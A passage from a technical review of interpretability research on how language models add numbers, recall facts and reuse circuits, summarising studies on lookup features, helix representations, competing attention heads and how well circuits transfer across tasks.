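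The feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues show why the model needs an intermediate step of this kind. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. If those inputs describe the two numbers separately, the total has the form g(a) + h(b), measured relative to the threshold. Now suppose that a feature should respond to any sum equal to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Rearranging the terms gives

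[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

If both brackets on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too. The feature would then also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5.

Splitting the work into two steps avoids the problem. One feature can detect a single combination, such as 6 and 9, and a later feature can collect every combination whose sum ends in 5. In the terms of the previous section, the lookup features act like AND gates and the later feature acts like an OR gate.

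### What the model reports about its method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The attribution graph for the answer in that conversation contained the same kinds of features as before and showed no sign of this school method, so the model's description can't be used to identify the circuit. The researchers think the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process.

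### The same feature in other calculations

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

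Sometimes the sum is only an intermediate step. Given "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the model continues with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push towards the output 9, but they also feed features that use the 9 in the multiplication, and other features that detect the type of expression favour the multiplication. An addition feature's effect on the output therefore depends on which other features are active. The graphs don't yet explain how the model determines when to add and which numbers to use across so many kinds of text.

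### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already reached a similar conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* by studying neurons directly. They examined four openly available models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems, and kept only the ones the models got right.

In Llama3-8B, activation patching identified a few attention heads that copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, and a series of MLP layers that produce the answer. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation.

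Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. On "226 − 68 =", for example, one neuron responds when the result is between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to even numbers, or to a remainder or digit pattern. Each rule adds a little to the logit of 158 until 158 has the highest logit. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules are partial and work in no fixed order.

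The researchers classified each neuron by comparing the problems that activated it most with the problems each rule should cover. They counted an overlap above 60% as a match. By this standard, 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation followed at least one rule.

They then tested the rules by ablation. Removing all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Other rules still supported the right answer, and some neurons did not respond to every problem that their rule should cover. Accuracy fell much further when they removed neurons chosen according to the rules that apply to a particular problem. In Pythia-6.9B and earlier saved copies of it, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

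Nikankin and colleagues found that when Llama3-8B got a problem wrong, the relevant neurons gave the right answer a somewhat smaller total boost than when it got one right. They had first suspected that difficult problems had too few rules, but the problems the model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons, on average. Counting the neurons that apply to a problem was therefore a poor guide to whether they would together produce the right answer.

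### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on the same 10,000 two-number sums, which the models got right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. They found that the representation of a number a is close to

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

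where C is a matrix fitted to the model. The first term grows steadily with the number, while the waves repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100. With a single wave, this would trace out a helix, so they call the whole pattern a generalised helix. The wave with period 2 separates odd from even numbers, and the one with period 10 follows the last digit.

To check whether the models use this pattern, researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then patched in a reconstruction of the correct one.

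| What they patched in | Largest increase in the right answer's logit |
|---|---|
| The full original activation | 8.34 |
| The helix (nine functions of the number) | 7.21 |
| The nine main directions of variation | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix therefore keeps most of the information that matters for addition. It did worse than the main directions of variation on three of the five other tasks tested, including multiplying by 1.5, so number representations probably contain more structure than the helix.

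They propose that GPT-J adds with the clock algorithm, which small networks use for modular addition:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the final position.
2. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
3. MLP layers 19 to 27 convert this helix into logits.

About 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to complete 80% of the prompts. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves in a, b and a + b, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the neurons' real inputs.

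The evidence is weakest for step 2. The researchers suspect that the model uses the same trigonometric identities as the small networks, but they could not isolate that calculation. The helix for a + b also mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they acknowledge that the clock algorithm could be one of several methods working together.

### Do the three accounts describe one mechanism?

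Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as did Kantamneni and Tegmark, so differences between models can't fully explain why their findings differ. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) also argues that different language models learn similar representations of numbers.

Much of the difference is in the level of description. Suppose that a neuron's input follows a wave in the sum s:

cos(2π(s − 5)/10)

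A cosine wave with period 10 that peaks when the sum s ends in 5 equals 1 at those sums and 0.81 when s ends in 4 or 6. A neuron that becomes active only when the wave is above 0.9 therefore responds only to sums ending in 5. This neuron could count as a heuristic in one paper and a trigonometric component in another. Similarly, a neuron with a threshold of 0.95 on a wave with period 100 that peaks at 92 responds to sums from 87 to 97. It also responds to sums from 187 to 197, which the steadily growing part of the helix could rule out.

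Ameisen and colleagues regard the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the clock method, and some of the features' operand plots resemble those of the neurons in GPT-J. They also found many of the same heuristics as Nikankin and colleagues, and showed how these feed into one another, forming a "graph of heuristics" rather than a bag.

But the accounts don't cover all the same parts. Some important features in Haiku respond to numbers that start with particular digits, and the waves don't describe those features. The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues couldn't classify may do something else.

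Researchers also disagree about how the model combines the two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect a general trigonometric calculation, whereas the attribution graphs show a table of memorised combinations. A helix for a + b is consistent with both, because a lookup table could write its answers in the same format. To settle the question, researchers would need to identify what the neurons in the middle MLP layers calculate, a step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate.

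Part of the disagreement may come from the methods. In a later review on the interpretability website Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure such as the helix into separate lookup features. Training rewards a transcoder for reproducing outputs with few active features, not for preserving the shape of the representation. The absence of a helix from the graphs is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks one. The other methods have biases too. Nikankin and colleagues defined their types of rule by hand, and Kantamneni and Tegmark included the period of 100 partly because people count in base 10.

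The same review describes a similar case in GPT-2, where the task is to pick an end year later than a war's starting year. Researchers at Goodfire found some transcoder features that worked only for starting years close to 11, and others that favoured large numbers whatever the starting year. One feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't seem to help. These findings looked different from earlier researchers' account of the same model. The review attributes the narrowness of the features largely to how transcoders are trained.

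On this evidence, the three accounts probably describe overlapping parts of one kind of mechanism, but it is too early to merge them into a single algorithm. All the openly available models above also represent each number in these problems as one token. Models that split numbers into digits must need a further method to combine the digits.

More recent research looks at how widely these mechanisms apply. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether the heuristic neurons stay the same when a problem appears as symbols, text or code. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) argues that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, even though modular addition might seem more natural.

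### What a single-prompt graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and even in those examples the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

A graph records how the model handled one prompt, so it can show how the model adds 36 and 59 without showing how it adds in general. For addition, researchers could plot every feature over all 10,000 problems. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled addition features from ordinary text alone, they made numerous mistakes, such as taking the feature for 6 and 9 to be a feature for any sum ending in 5. For most behaviours, nobody can list all the inputs and catch such mistakes.

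Unexplained error can also block the analysis completely. In one test, a user asked in scrambled spelling for malicious code, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features.

Fixed attention patterns cause a different kind of failure. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph shows only that information about "Sally" moved from the earlier "Sally" to the output. It doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is the main thing an explanation of induction should include.

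### Tracing attention through features

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover attention. Before softmax, the score that decides how much one position attends to another depends on the residual stream at both positions. If each stream is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for each pair:

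score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢ · W gⱼ) + bias and error terms

The attending position has features with directions fᵢ and activations aᵢ, and the position it might attend to has features with directions gⱼ and activations bⱼ. W combines the head's query and key weights. The largest terms in the attention score show which pairs of features contributed most to the head's attention. A second calculation measures how much each head contributed to each connection in the graph.

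In the "Aunt Sally" example, heads at the first "Sally" attend to the title before the name and copy over the information that the name is an aunt's. Heads at the second "Aunt" then attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the attention calculation of the relevant heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". The overall structure matches the induction circuit in small transformers, but the heads match on the kind of name as well as on exact words.

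Several matches can also work in parallel. If a text names an aunt "Mary Sue" and later reaches "Aunt Mary", one pair of features matches "Mary" with the word that followed it earlier, and another matches the names of aunts. Each pair adds to the attention score independently.

The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to change its behaviour on "Aunt Sally". They suspect that other heads were compensating, as in the Hydra effect. When they held those heads' attention patterns fixed, they got the same result by intervening on fewer than half as many heads.

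The method also explained how the model answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The original graph showed little more than a connection from the option "B" to the answer "B". The graph that included attention showed heads attending to features that mark an answer as correct. Moving those features to another option changed the model's choice.

The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so Kamath and colleagues place features at every layer and trace one layer at a time. They do this with sparse autoencoders, which break the residual stream into features instead of imitating the MLP layers. But effects through the MLP layers are then no longer linear, and the graph may apply even more narrowly to the prompt it came from.

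The scores still don't fully explain where a head attends, because softmax can give a position more attention just because another position's score falls. The method calculates scores for every position, but researchers have to look through them by hand to find the ones that mattered.

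## Recalling facts: mechanisms that add, compete and suppress

Language models recall facts much as Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers, by combining pieces of evidence that would rarely be enough alone. But the mechanisms behind factual recall can also oppose one another or switch one another off, and then we can't reliably predict the combined result from their separate effects.

### Partial answers that add up

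Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" in the language model Pythia-2.8B. They wrote 106 prompts covering 10 relations and found four kinds of component that raise the logit of the right answer:

- **Subject heads** attend to "The Colosseum" and promote words associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- **Relation heads** attend to "is in the country of" and promote many countries, whatever the subject is.
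- **Mixed heads** attend to both and do both jobs.
- **MLP layers** at the last position promote many countries without favouring the right one.

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the four combine. Each is the amount a group of components adds to a word's logit.

| Word | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP layers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
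| Spain | 0 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Rome | 1.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| ancient | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 |

The subject heads alone favour "Rome", while the relation heads and the MLP layers favour "Spain". "Italy" wins because it is the only word that gets strong support from both the subject and the relation. The real model's ranking for this prompt has the same pattern, with "Italy" first, "Albania" second, "Rome" third and "ancient" 34th.

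Chughtai and colleagues speculate that adding up several simple circuits is easier for a model than building one long one. In their example, a network recognises multiples of 6 by adding 1 if a number is a multiple of 2, adding 1 if it is a multiple of 3, and always subtracting 1.5. The total is positive only if the number is a multiple of both.

### Separating the four mechanisms

A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so the researchers could split one head's contribution by position. With the normalisation factor held fixed, attending from position i to position j adds

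A(i,j) · (u_t · W_O W_V x(j))

to the logit of token t. Here u_t is the unembedding direction for t, and the other symbols are those of the earlier formula for a head's output. The researchers count a head as a subject head if the subject's words contribute, on average, over ten times as much to the right answer as the relation's words do. For a relation head, the ratio is reversed, and mixed heads fall in between. Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that these boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

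Subject heads often promote words that are irrelevant to what the prompt asks for. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one subject head still promotes "basketball". The output of relation heads depends little on the subject. Patching the outputs of the five strongest relation heads from a prompt about one subject into a prompt about another did not change performance on sports prompts on average, and made one of two measures slightly worse on country prompts.

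Across all the prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These are shares of the support only, because the calculation leaves out several components that push against the answer. The researchers also cut each group's direct path to the logits and measured how much the loss increased:

| Relation | Normal loss | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP layers |
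|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is in the country of | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| plays the sport of | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| is a professor at the university of | 0.62 | +128% | +503% | +79% | +714% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

All four mechanisms matter, but their importance depends heavily on the relation.

Chughtai and colleagues found that the contributions to the logits come from different sources and that most would not give the right answer alone. That these contributions add up is not much of a discovery. In any transformer, the components' direct contributions sum to the logits once the normalisation factor is fixed, and cutting only the direct paths prevents later components from responding.

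Other measures don't add even when the logits do. In the invented example, "Italy" leads "Spain" by 2.4. Removing the subject heads cuts the lead by 1.5, and removing the mixed heads cuts it by 1.4. "Italy" still leads after either removal, but not after both. A researcher who recorded only the model's answer might conclude that the two groups back each other up, although neither changes when the other is removed. The percentages in the table above can't be added either, because loss is not a linear function of the logits.

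The mechanisms are also less separate in a larger model. In Pythia-6.9B, one relation head promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, although it attends only to the words of the relation. Chughtai and colleagues suspected that earlier heads had copied information about the player onto those words. When they blocked attention from the relation to the subject, the head promoted the same sports for every player.

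### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested models on prompts that supply a false answer, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple". On 10,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small favoured the copied answer 96% of the time.

Several heads in layers 9 and 10 strongly promote the copied word, including 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the three name movers from the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John. The two negative heads from the same circuit, 10.7 and 11.10, oppose them and account for about 70% of all the attention heads' contributions against the copied word.

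The two negative heads attend to the copied word, "Google", and lower its logit, which is the main reason "Apple" gains. When Ortu and colleagues ablated both heads, the share of true answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. When they instead multiplied these heads' attention to the false answer by five, the share rose from 4.13% to 50%. Changing three heads in Pythia-6.9B in the same way raised the share from 30% to 50%. They chose five because it gave the most true answers of the four factors they tried.

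Suppression of this kind makes separate effects misleading. Suppose that copying adds c to the logit of "Google", the negative heads remove a fraction s of that, and recall gives "Apple" an advantage of f. Then

lead of "Google" = c − s·c − f

With the invented values c = 6, s = 0.3 and f = 2, the lead is 2.2. Removing the copying heads lowers it by 4.2, and removing the negative heads raises it by 1.8. Adding these effects predicts a lead of −0.2 after removing both sets of heads, but the formula gives −2 because the negative heads have nothing to suppress once the copying heads are gone.

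In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) found a head that favours the stored answer more directly. Their prompts state, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, then ask for Poland's capital. They tested Pythia-1.4B on 62,992 pairs of a country and a false capital. The model gave the stored capital more often for countries that appeared frequently in its training data.

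Yu and colleagues scaled the output of one "memory head", 15.7, by a factor of −0.7. The model then gave the false capital 86.2% of the time, up from 26%, and the true one 4% of the time, down from 43%. This probably overstates how much the head matters in the intact model, because a negative factor reverses the head's output instead of just removing it. Making the model rely more on memory was harder, and strengthening the same head raised the share of true capitals only to about 50%. The researchers suggest that changing attention may not be enough when MLP layers store much of the knowledge.

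Head 15.7 also seems to specialise in geography rather than in stored facts generally. Its weights promote many geographical words. On a wider set of facts, the same intervention reduced both kinds of answer and produced more invalid ones.

### The balance in other prompts and larger models

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiments on Google and Apple. They found that without the false statement, GPT-2 small's top prediction was the true answer for only 5,179 of the original 10,000 prompts. For many of the others, there may have been little stored knowledge for the false statement to compete with. On a corrected set of prompts, strengthening the two negative heads still raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%.

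A change of wording had about the same effect as changing the heads. When the prompt ended with a question ("What company developed iPhone?") instead of repeating the sentence, the share of true answers was 49.8% without any intervention. The researchers then strengthened the two heads on these 4,329 question prompts:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The true one | 2,158 | 2,751 |
| The false one from the prompt | 2,171 | 175 |
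| Something else | 0 | 1,403 |

The false answer almost disappeared, but in most of those cases a third answer replaced it. We would expect this if the heads suppress copying without promoting the fact.

The intervention also worked better for some topics than others. More than half of the original prompts were about vehicles or computers and electronics, where product names often include the company's name, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". True answers became the majority in those two categories and in internet and telecoms, but not in any other category.

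In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head that strongly favoured the copied answer. Disabling it, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the fact, raised the share of true answers from 15% to only 22%. They could not tell whether more heads are involved in this model or their method had missed the important ones. Backup heads could also explain the weak effect.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) measured the same conflict in 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models tended to give the stored answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and reliance on memory. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test, even without a false statement in the prompt, so their use of the false answer does not show that copying overrode recall.

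The balance was also unstable within a single model. In Qwen3-14B, rephrasing the question changed how often the model favored the stored answer over the false one by up to 95 percentage points according to the detailed results, although the abstract gives the largest change as 80. Inserting an unrelated passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's use of the false answer from 29% to 93%, while a similar passage reduced it by as much as 39 points in some other models. Further training after the initial text-prediction stage reduced reliance on memory by an average of 13 points in the Qwen3 models but increased it by 21 points in the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models.

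These are measurements of behaviour, so they don't identify the components responsible. But Fouilhé and colleagues also describe work by Li and colleagues (2025), who found that heads favouring the context and heads favouring memory can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. If so, even a correct list of which heads support which side would apply only to some prompts. Li and colleagues also found that the combined effect of several interventions isn't necessarily the sum of their separate effects.

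### Two routes from Dallas to Austin

Parallel mechanisms can support the same answer instead of competing. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". In Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals in general. The Texas and "say a capital" features together support "Austin". Another route runs from Dallas to "Austin" without going through Texas.

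The researchers tested the graph by pushing groups of features to negative values in the original model:

- Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the "say a capital" features. The model named other state capitals.
- Inhibiting the features for "capital" weakened the "say a capital" features but left the Texas features largely unchanged.
- Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made the model continue with something other than a capital.

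The researchers then inhibited the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the two-step route affects the answer, because a model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin should not change its answer when the state features are swapped.

We learn less about the direct route from these interventions. Inhibiting the Dallas features should weaken both routes, so it can't separate their effects. After the swap to California, the Dallas features were still present and could still support "Austin", but the model answered "Sacramento". The two-step route was therefore stronger under these experimental conditions, though this doesn't show how much each route normally contributes. Some swaps needed a stronger intervention, particularly when the replacement was not a US state.

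### The default "can't answer" circuit

Claude 3.5 Haiku also has a circuit that can block an answer altogether. Michael Batkin is not a well-known athlete. When the model continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it made up the answer "pickleball". But when a user asked the same model, acting as an assistant, which sport he plays, it apologised and said it could not find a record of him.

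In the graph for the apology, features related to sports still promote naming a sport, but "can't answer" features outweigh them. The assistant format activates the "can't answer" features, so they seem to be on by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. For Michael Jordan, features that represent him activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibit both the "can't answer" and "unfamiliar name" features. The model then answers "Basketball".

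Lindsey and colleagues tested this circuit by intervening on its features. When they activated the known-answer and known-entity features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they inhibited the known-answer features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical".

The same circuit helps explain a naturally occurring mistake. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper from his field that he did not write. Several known-answer and known-entity features were weakly active, probably because the model recognised his name, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features, so the model could give a plausible guess. When the researchers inhibited the recognition features strongly enough, the model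 declined to answer. Asked about a less famous researcher, Josh Batson, it declined without intervention, but it invented a paper when the researchers activated the same features.

This account is incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, so Lindsey and colleagues suspect they have found only part of the mechanism.

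### Thresholds and joint effects

An invented example shows why a circuit like this is harder to predict than a sum. Suppose that the "can't answer" signal is

max(0, 3 − r)

where r is the total inhibition from recognition features, and the model declines whenever the signal is above 1. Now suppose that two recognition features can each contribute to r:

| Strength of each feature | Signal with one active | Signal with both active | Result |
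|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.4 | The model declines in both cases |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | The model answers only if both are active |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | The model answers in both cases |

The circuit is the same in every row. In the first row, the two features appear to do nothing, although adding a third feature of the same strength would make the model answer. They behave like an AND gate in the second row and an OR gate in the third.

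Whether the effects of circuits combine predictably (premise 3 of the argument from parts to whole) therefore depends on what researchers know about the interaction. When circuits contribute directly to the logits, researchers only need to know the size of each contribution. For suppression, they also need to know which signal the suppressing component responds to. When a circuit has a threshold, they need to know how close it is to that threshold on the given prompt. The Karpathy example shows why this matters, since even weak recognition can be enough for the model to give an invented answer.

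## Whether a circuit carries over to other inputs and tasks

A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour on the prompts researchers used to find it, yet fail when the task is slightly harder or worded differently. This bears on premise 2 of the argument from parts to whole, that the same mechanism handles all inputs of a given kind.

### A faithful circuit that contains two mechanisms

Most automated methods average each edge's score over all the prompts and return a single circuit, so they can't reveal that the model uses different mechanisms for different prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) demonstrated this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing simple addition with entity binding. In entity binding, a prompt lists the items in several boxes and the model has to name the item in one of them. The table shows the faithfulness of circuits made of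 the top 5% of edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where a score of 1 matches the full model.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for addition and entity binding each fail on the other task, but the circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks works on both. Of its edges, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for entity binding, and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit therefore doesn't work through a shared mechanism that the separate searches missed, and high faithfulness is no evidence that a circuit is a single mechanism.

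The same figures suggest that the addition circuit contains many unnecessary edges. If the circuits are the same size, the mixed circuit includes only about 43% of the addition circuit, yet it does just as well on addition.

### Versions of the same task

Could the same thing happen within a single task? Rai and colleagues wrote 32 versions of four tasks, changing the complexity, the syntax or the subject matter. For the name task, for example, they used three people instead of two, or single letters instead of names. They then found a circuit for each version and tested it on other versions:

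shortfall = (faithfulness of B's own circuit on B) − (faithfulness of A's circuit on B)

They counted the transfer from A to B as a failure if the shortfall was larger than random variation in the test prompts could explain. The table combines the results from GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
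| Name task | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Of the 136 pairs, 101 come from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Transfer succeeded every time for sequence completion, which depends on induction heads. In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs for the name task transferred in both directions.

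Transfer in only one direction is hard to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may only overlap. In Llama, for instance, a circuit for sums of three numbers also worked on sums of two, but a circuit for sums of two didn't work on sums of three. We would expect this result if adding three numbers takes everything that adding two does and something more. The seven pairs where neither circuit transfers are the best evidence for different mechanisms.

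Some of the failures are large but gradual. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on prompts about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth item. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared 60% to 76% of their combined edges, while those for the first and eighth shared 41%. This steady decline looks more like a changing balance among several mechanisms than a switch between two. Rai and colleagues cite Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025), who found three interacting mechanisms for entity binding.

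However, edge overlap poorly predicts whether a circuit will transfer. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs where neither circuit transferred, 0.55 where one did, and 0.54 where both did.

Nainani and colleagues (2024) also tested the name circuit on altered prompts and found that the model reuses it but adds input edges, according to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026). Transfer could therefore work in only one direction, because a circuit with the extra edges may still handle the original prompts, while the original circuit lacks edges that the new prompts need. Franco and colleagues (2026), whom Rai and colleagues also cite, found several circuits for the name task and recommend explaining particular prompts rather than whole tasks.

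### Grouping prompts before finding circuits

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups before searching for circuits. They call this data-driven circuit discovery, and their version of it works as follows:

1. Score every edge separately for each prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these very long lists of marks to 20 numbers per prompt, and use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar numbers.
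4. Run an existing circuit-finding method on each group.

When given a mix of prompts from different tasks, the method formed groups that each contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 small, it produced four groups for the name task and three for sequence completion. The circuits for each task had a faithfulness near zero on almost all prompts from the other task.

The results were less clear within a single task. For the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the method largely separated the two versions. At least 87% of the prompts landed in a group dominated by one version, compared with 50% for a random split. But only four of the seven pairs produced circuits that clearly worked on different versions, and random splits also showed some such difference for two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the groups did not consistently reveal more structure than random ones. The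 researchers also had to set the number of groups themselves, because the automatic criterion split these smaller datasets into too many groups.

Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses and don't claim that each one corresponds to a mechanism. These hypotheses depend on many choices about clustering and on the edge scores reflecting what the model does. They also leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group and what to do with groups that nobody can describe.

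### Reuse in a different task

If every task had its own circuit, a full catalogue could be as hard to understand as the model itself. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found evidence that not every task has its own circuit. They first confirmed that GPT-2 medium has a version of the name circuit. They then gave the model lists of three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asked for the colour of one.

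Among the most important 2% of heads for each task, 25 of 32 (78%) were the same. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and later heads copy the answer. The tasks differ mainly in the step between. In the name task, S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from one of the names. In the colour task, "content gatherer" heads instead pass the same movers information about which object the question is about. When Merullo and colleagues blocked this transfer of information from the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as picking one of the three colours at random.

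The overlap depends on the 2% cutoff, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure it. But not every pair of tasks has such overlap. The circuit that GPT-2 small uses to pick a later year shares essentially no heads with its name circuit.

GPT-2 medium chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time. The S-inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over several colours instead of picking out the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced three of these heads and one negative head to attend to the two wrong colours:

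| Heads changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Three S-inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| One negative head | 78.1% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The experiment tested whether the S-inhibition heads affect the movers in the same way as in the name task, and they did. The movers attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the logits on average. The model didn't solve the task by itself, because the researchers supplied the answer by choosing which colours to suppress. The result for the negative head is less informative, since that head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to.

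Adding the two separate gains, 31.9 and 28.5 points, to the starting accuracy would give an impossible 110%. The effects of changing several heads therefore need not be additive, even when the same heads are reused.

A head's role can also differ between models. The negative heads in GPT-2 small suppress the correct name, but the one in GPT-2 medium attends to the repeated name and suppresses it, which helps the model answer correctly.

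### Joining circuits

If circuits are reusable building blocks, joining two of them might produce something that neither does alone. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a transformer with about 58 million weights on ten operations on strings, along with combinations of them. They found a circuit for each operation by learning which neuron activations to keep and which to replace with an average. These are some of the operations:

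| Operation | Result for A B C D |
|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D |
| Echo | A B C D D |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| Reverse | D C B A |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

Circuits for similar operations partly contain one another. The repeat circuit can copy a string with 90% accuracy, and most of the copy circuit lies inside the larger circuits. But the copy circuit performs poorly on repeat, even though repeating a string is just copying it twice. Overlap was again a poor guide to function, because the reverse, swap and shift circuits share many neurons but mostly can't do one another's tasks.

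Averaging over a whole output can hide such failures. Mondorf and colleagues ran the copy circuit on the swap task and scored how well it matched the full model. It scored 0.64 over the whole string, but only 0.01 where the correct outputs for copy and swap differ.

To join two circuits, the researchers kept every neuron that belonged to either. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could do echo alone, but together they reached 78% on it. Joining the swap and reverse circuits gave only 33% on shift.

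Combining circuits also reduced accuracy. The reverse circuit reversed strings with 96% accuracy and the swap circuit with 27%, but the combined circuit reached only 45%. If the circuits were independent modules, adding one should not impair the other. The order in which they are combined also matters, because the neurons outside both circuits keep their average values from the first circuit's task.

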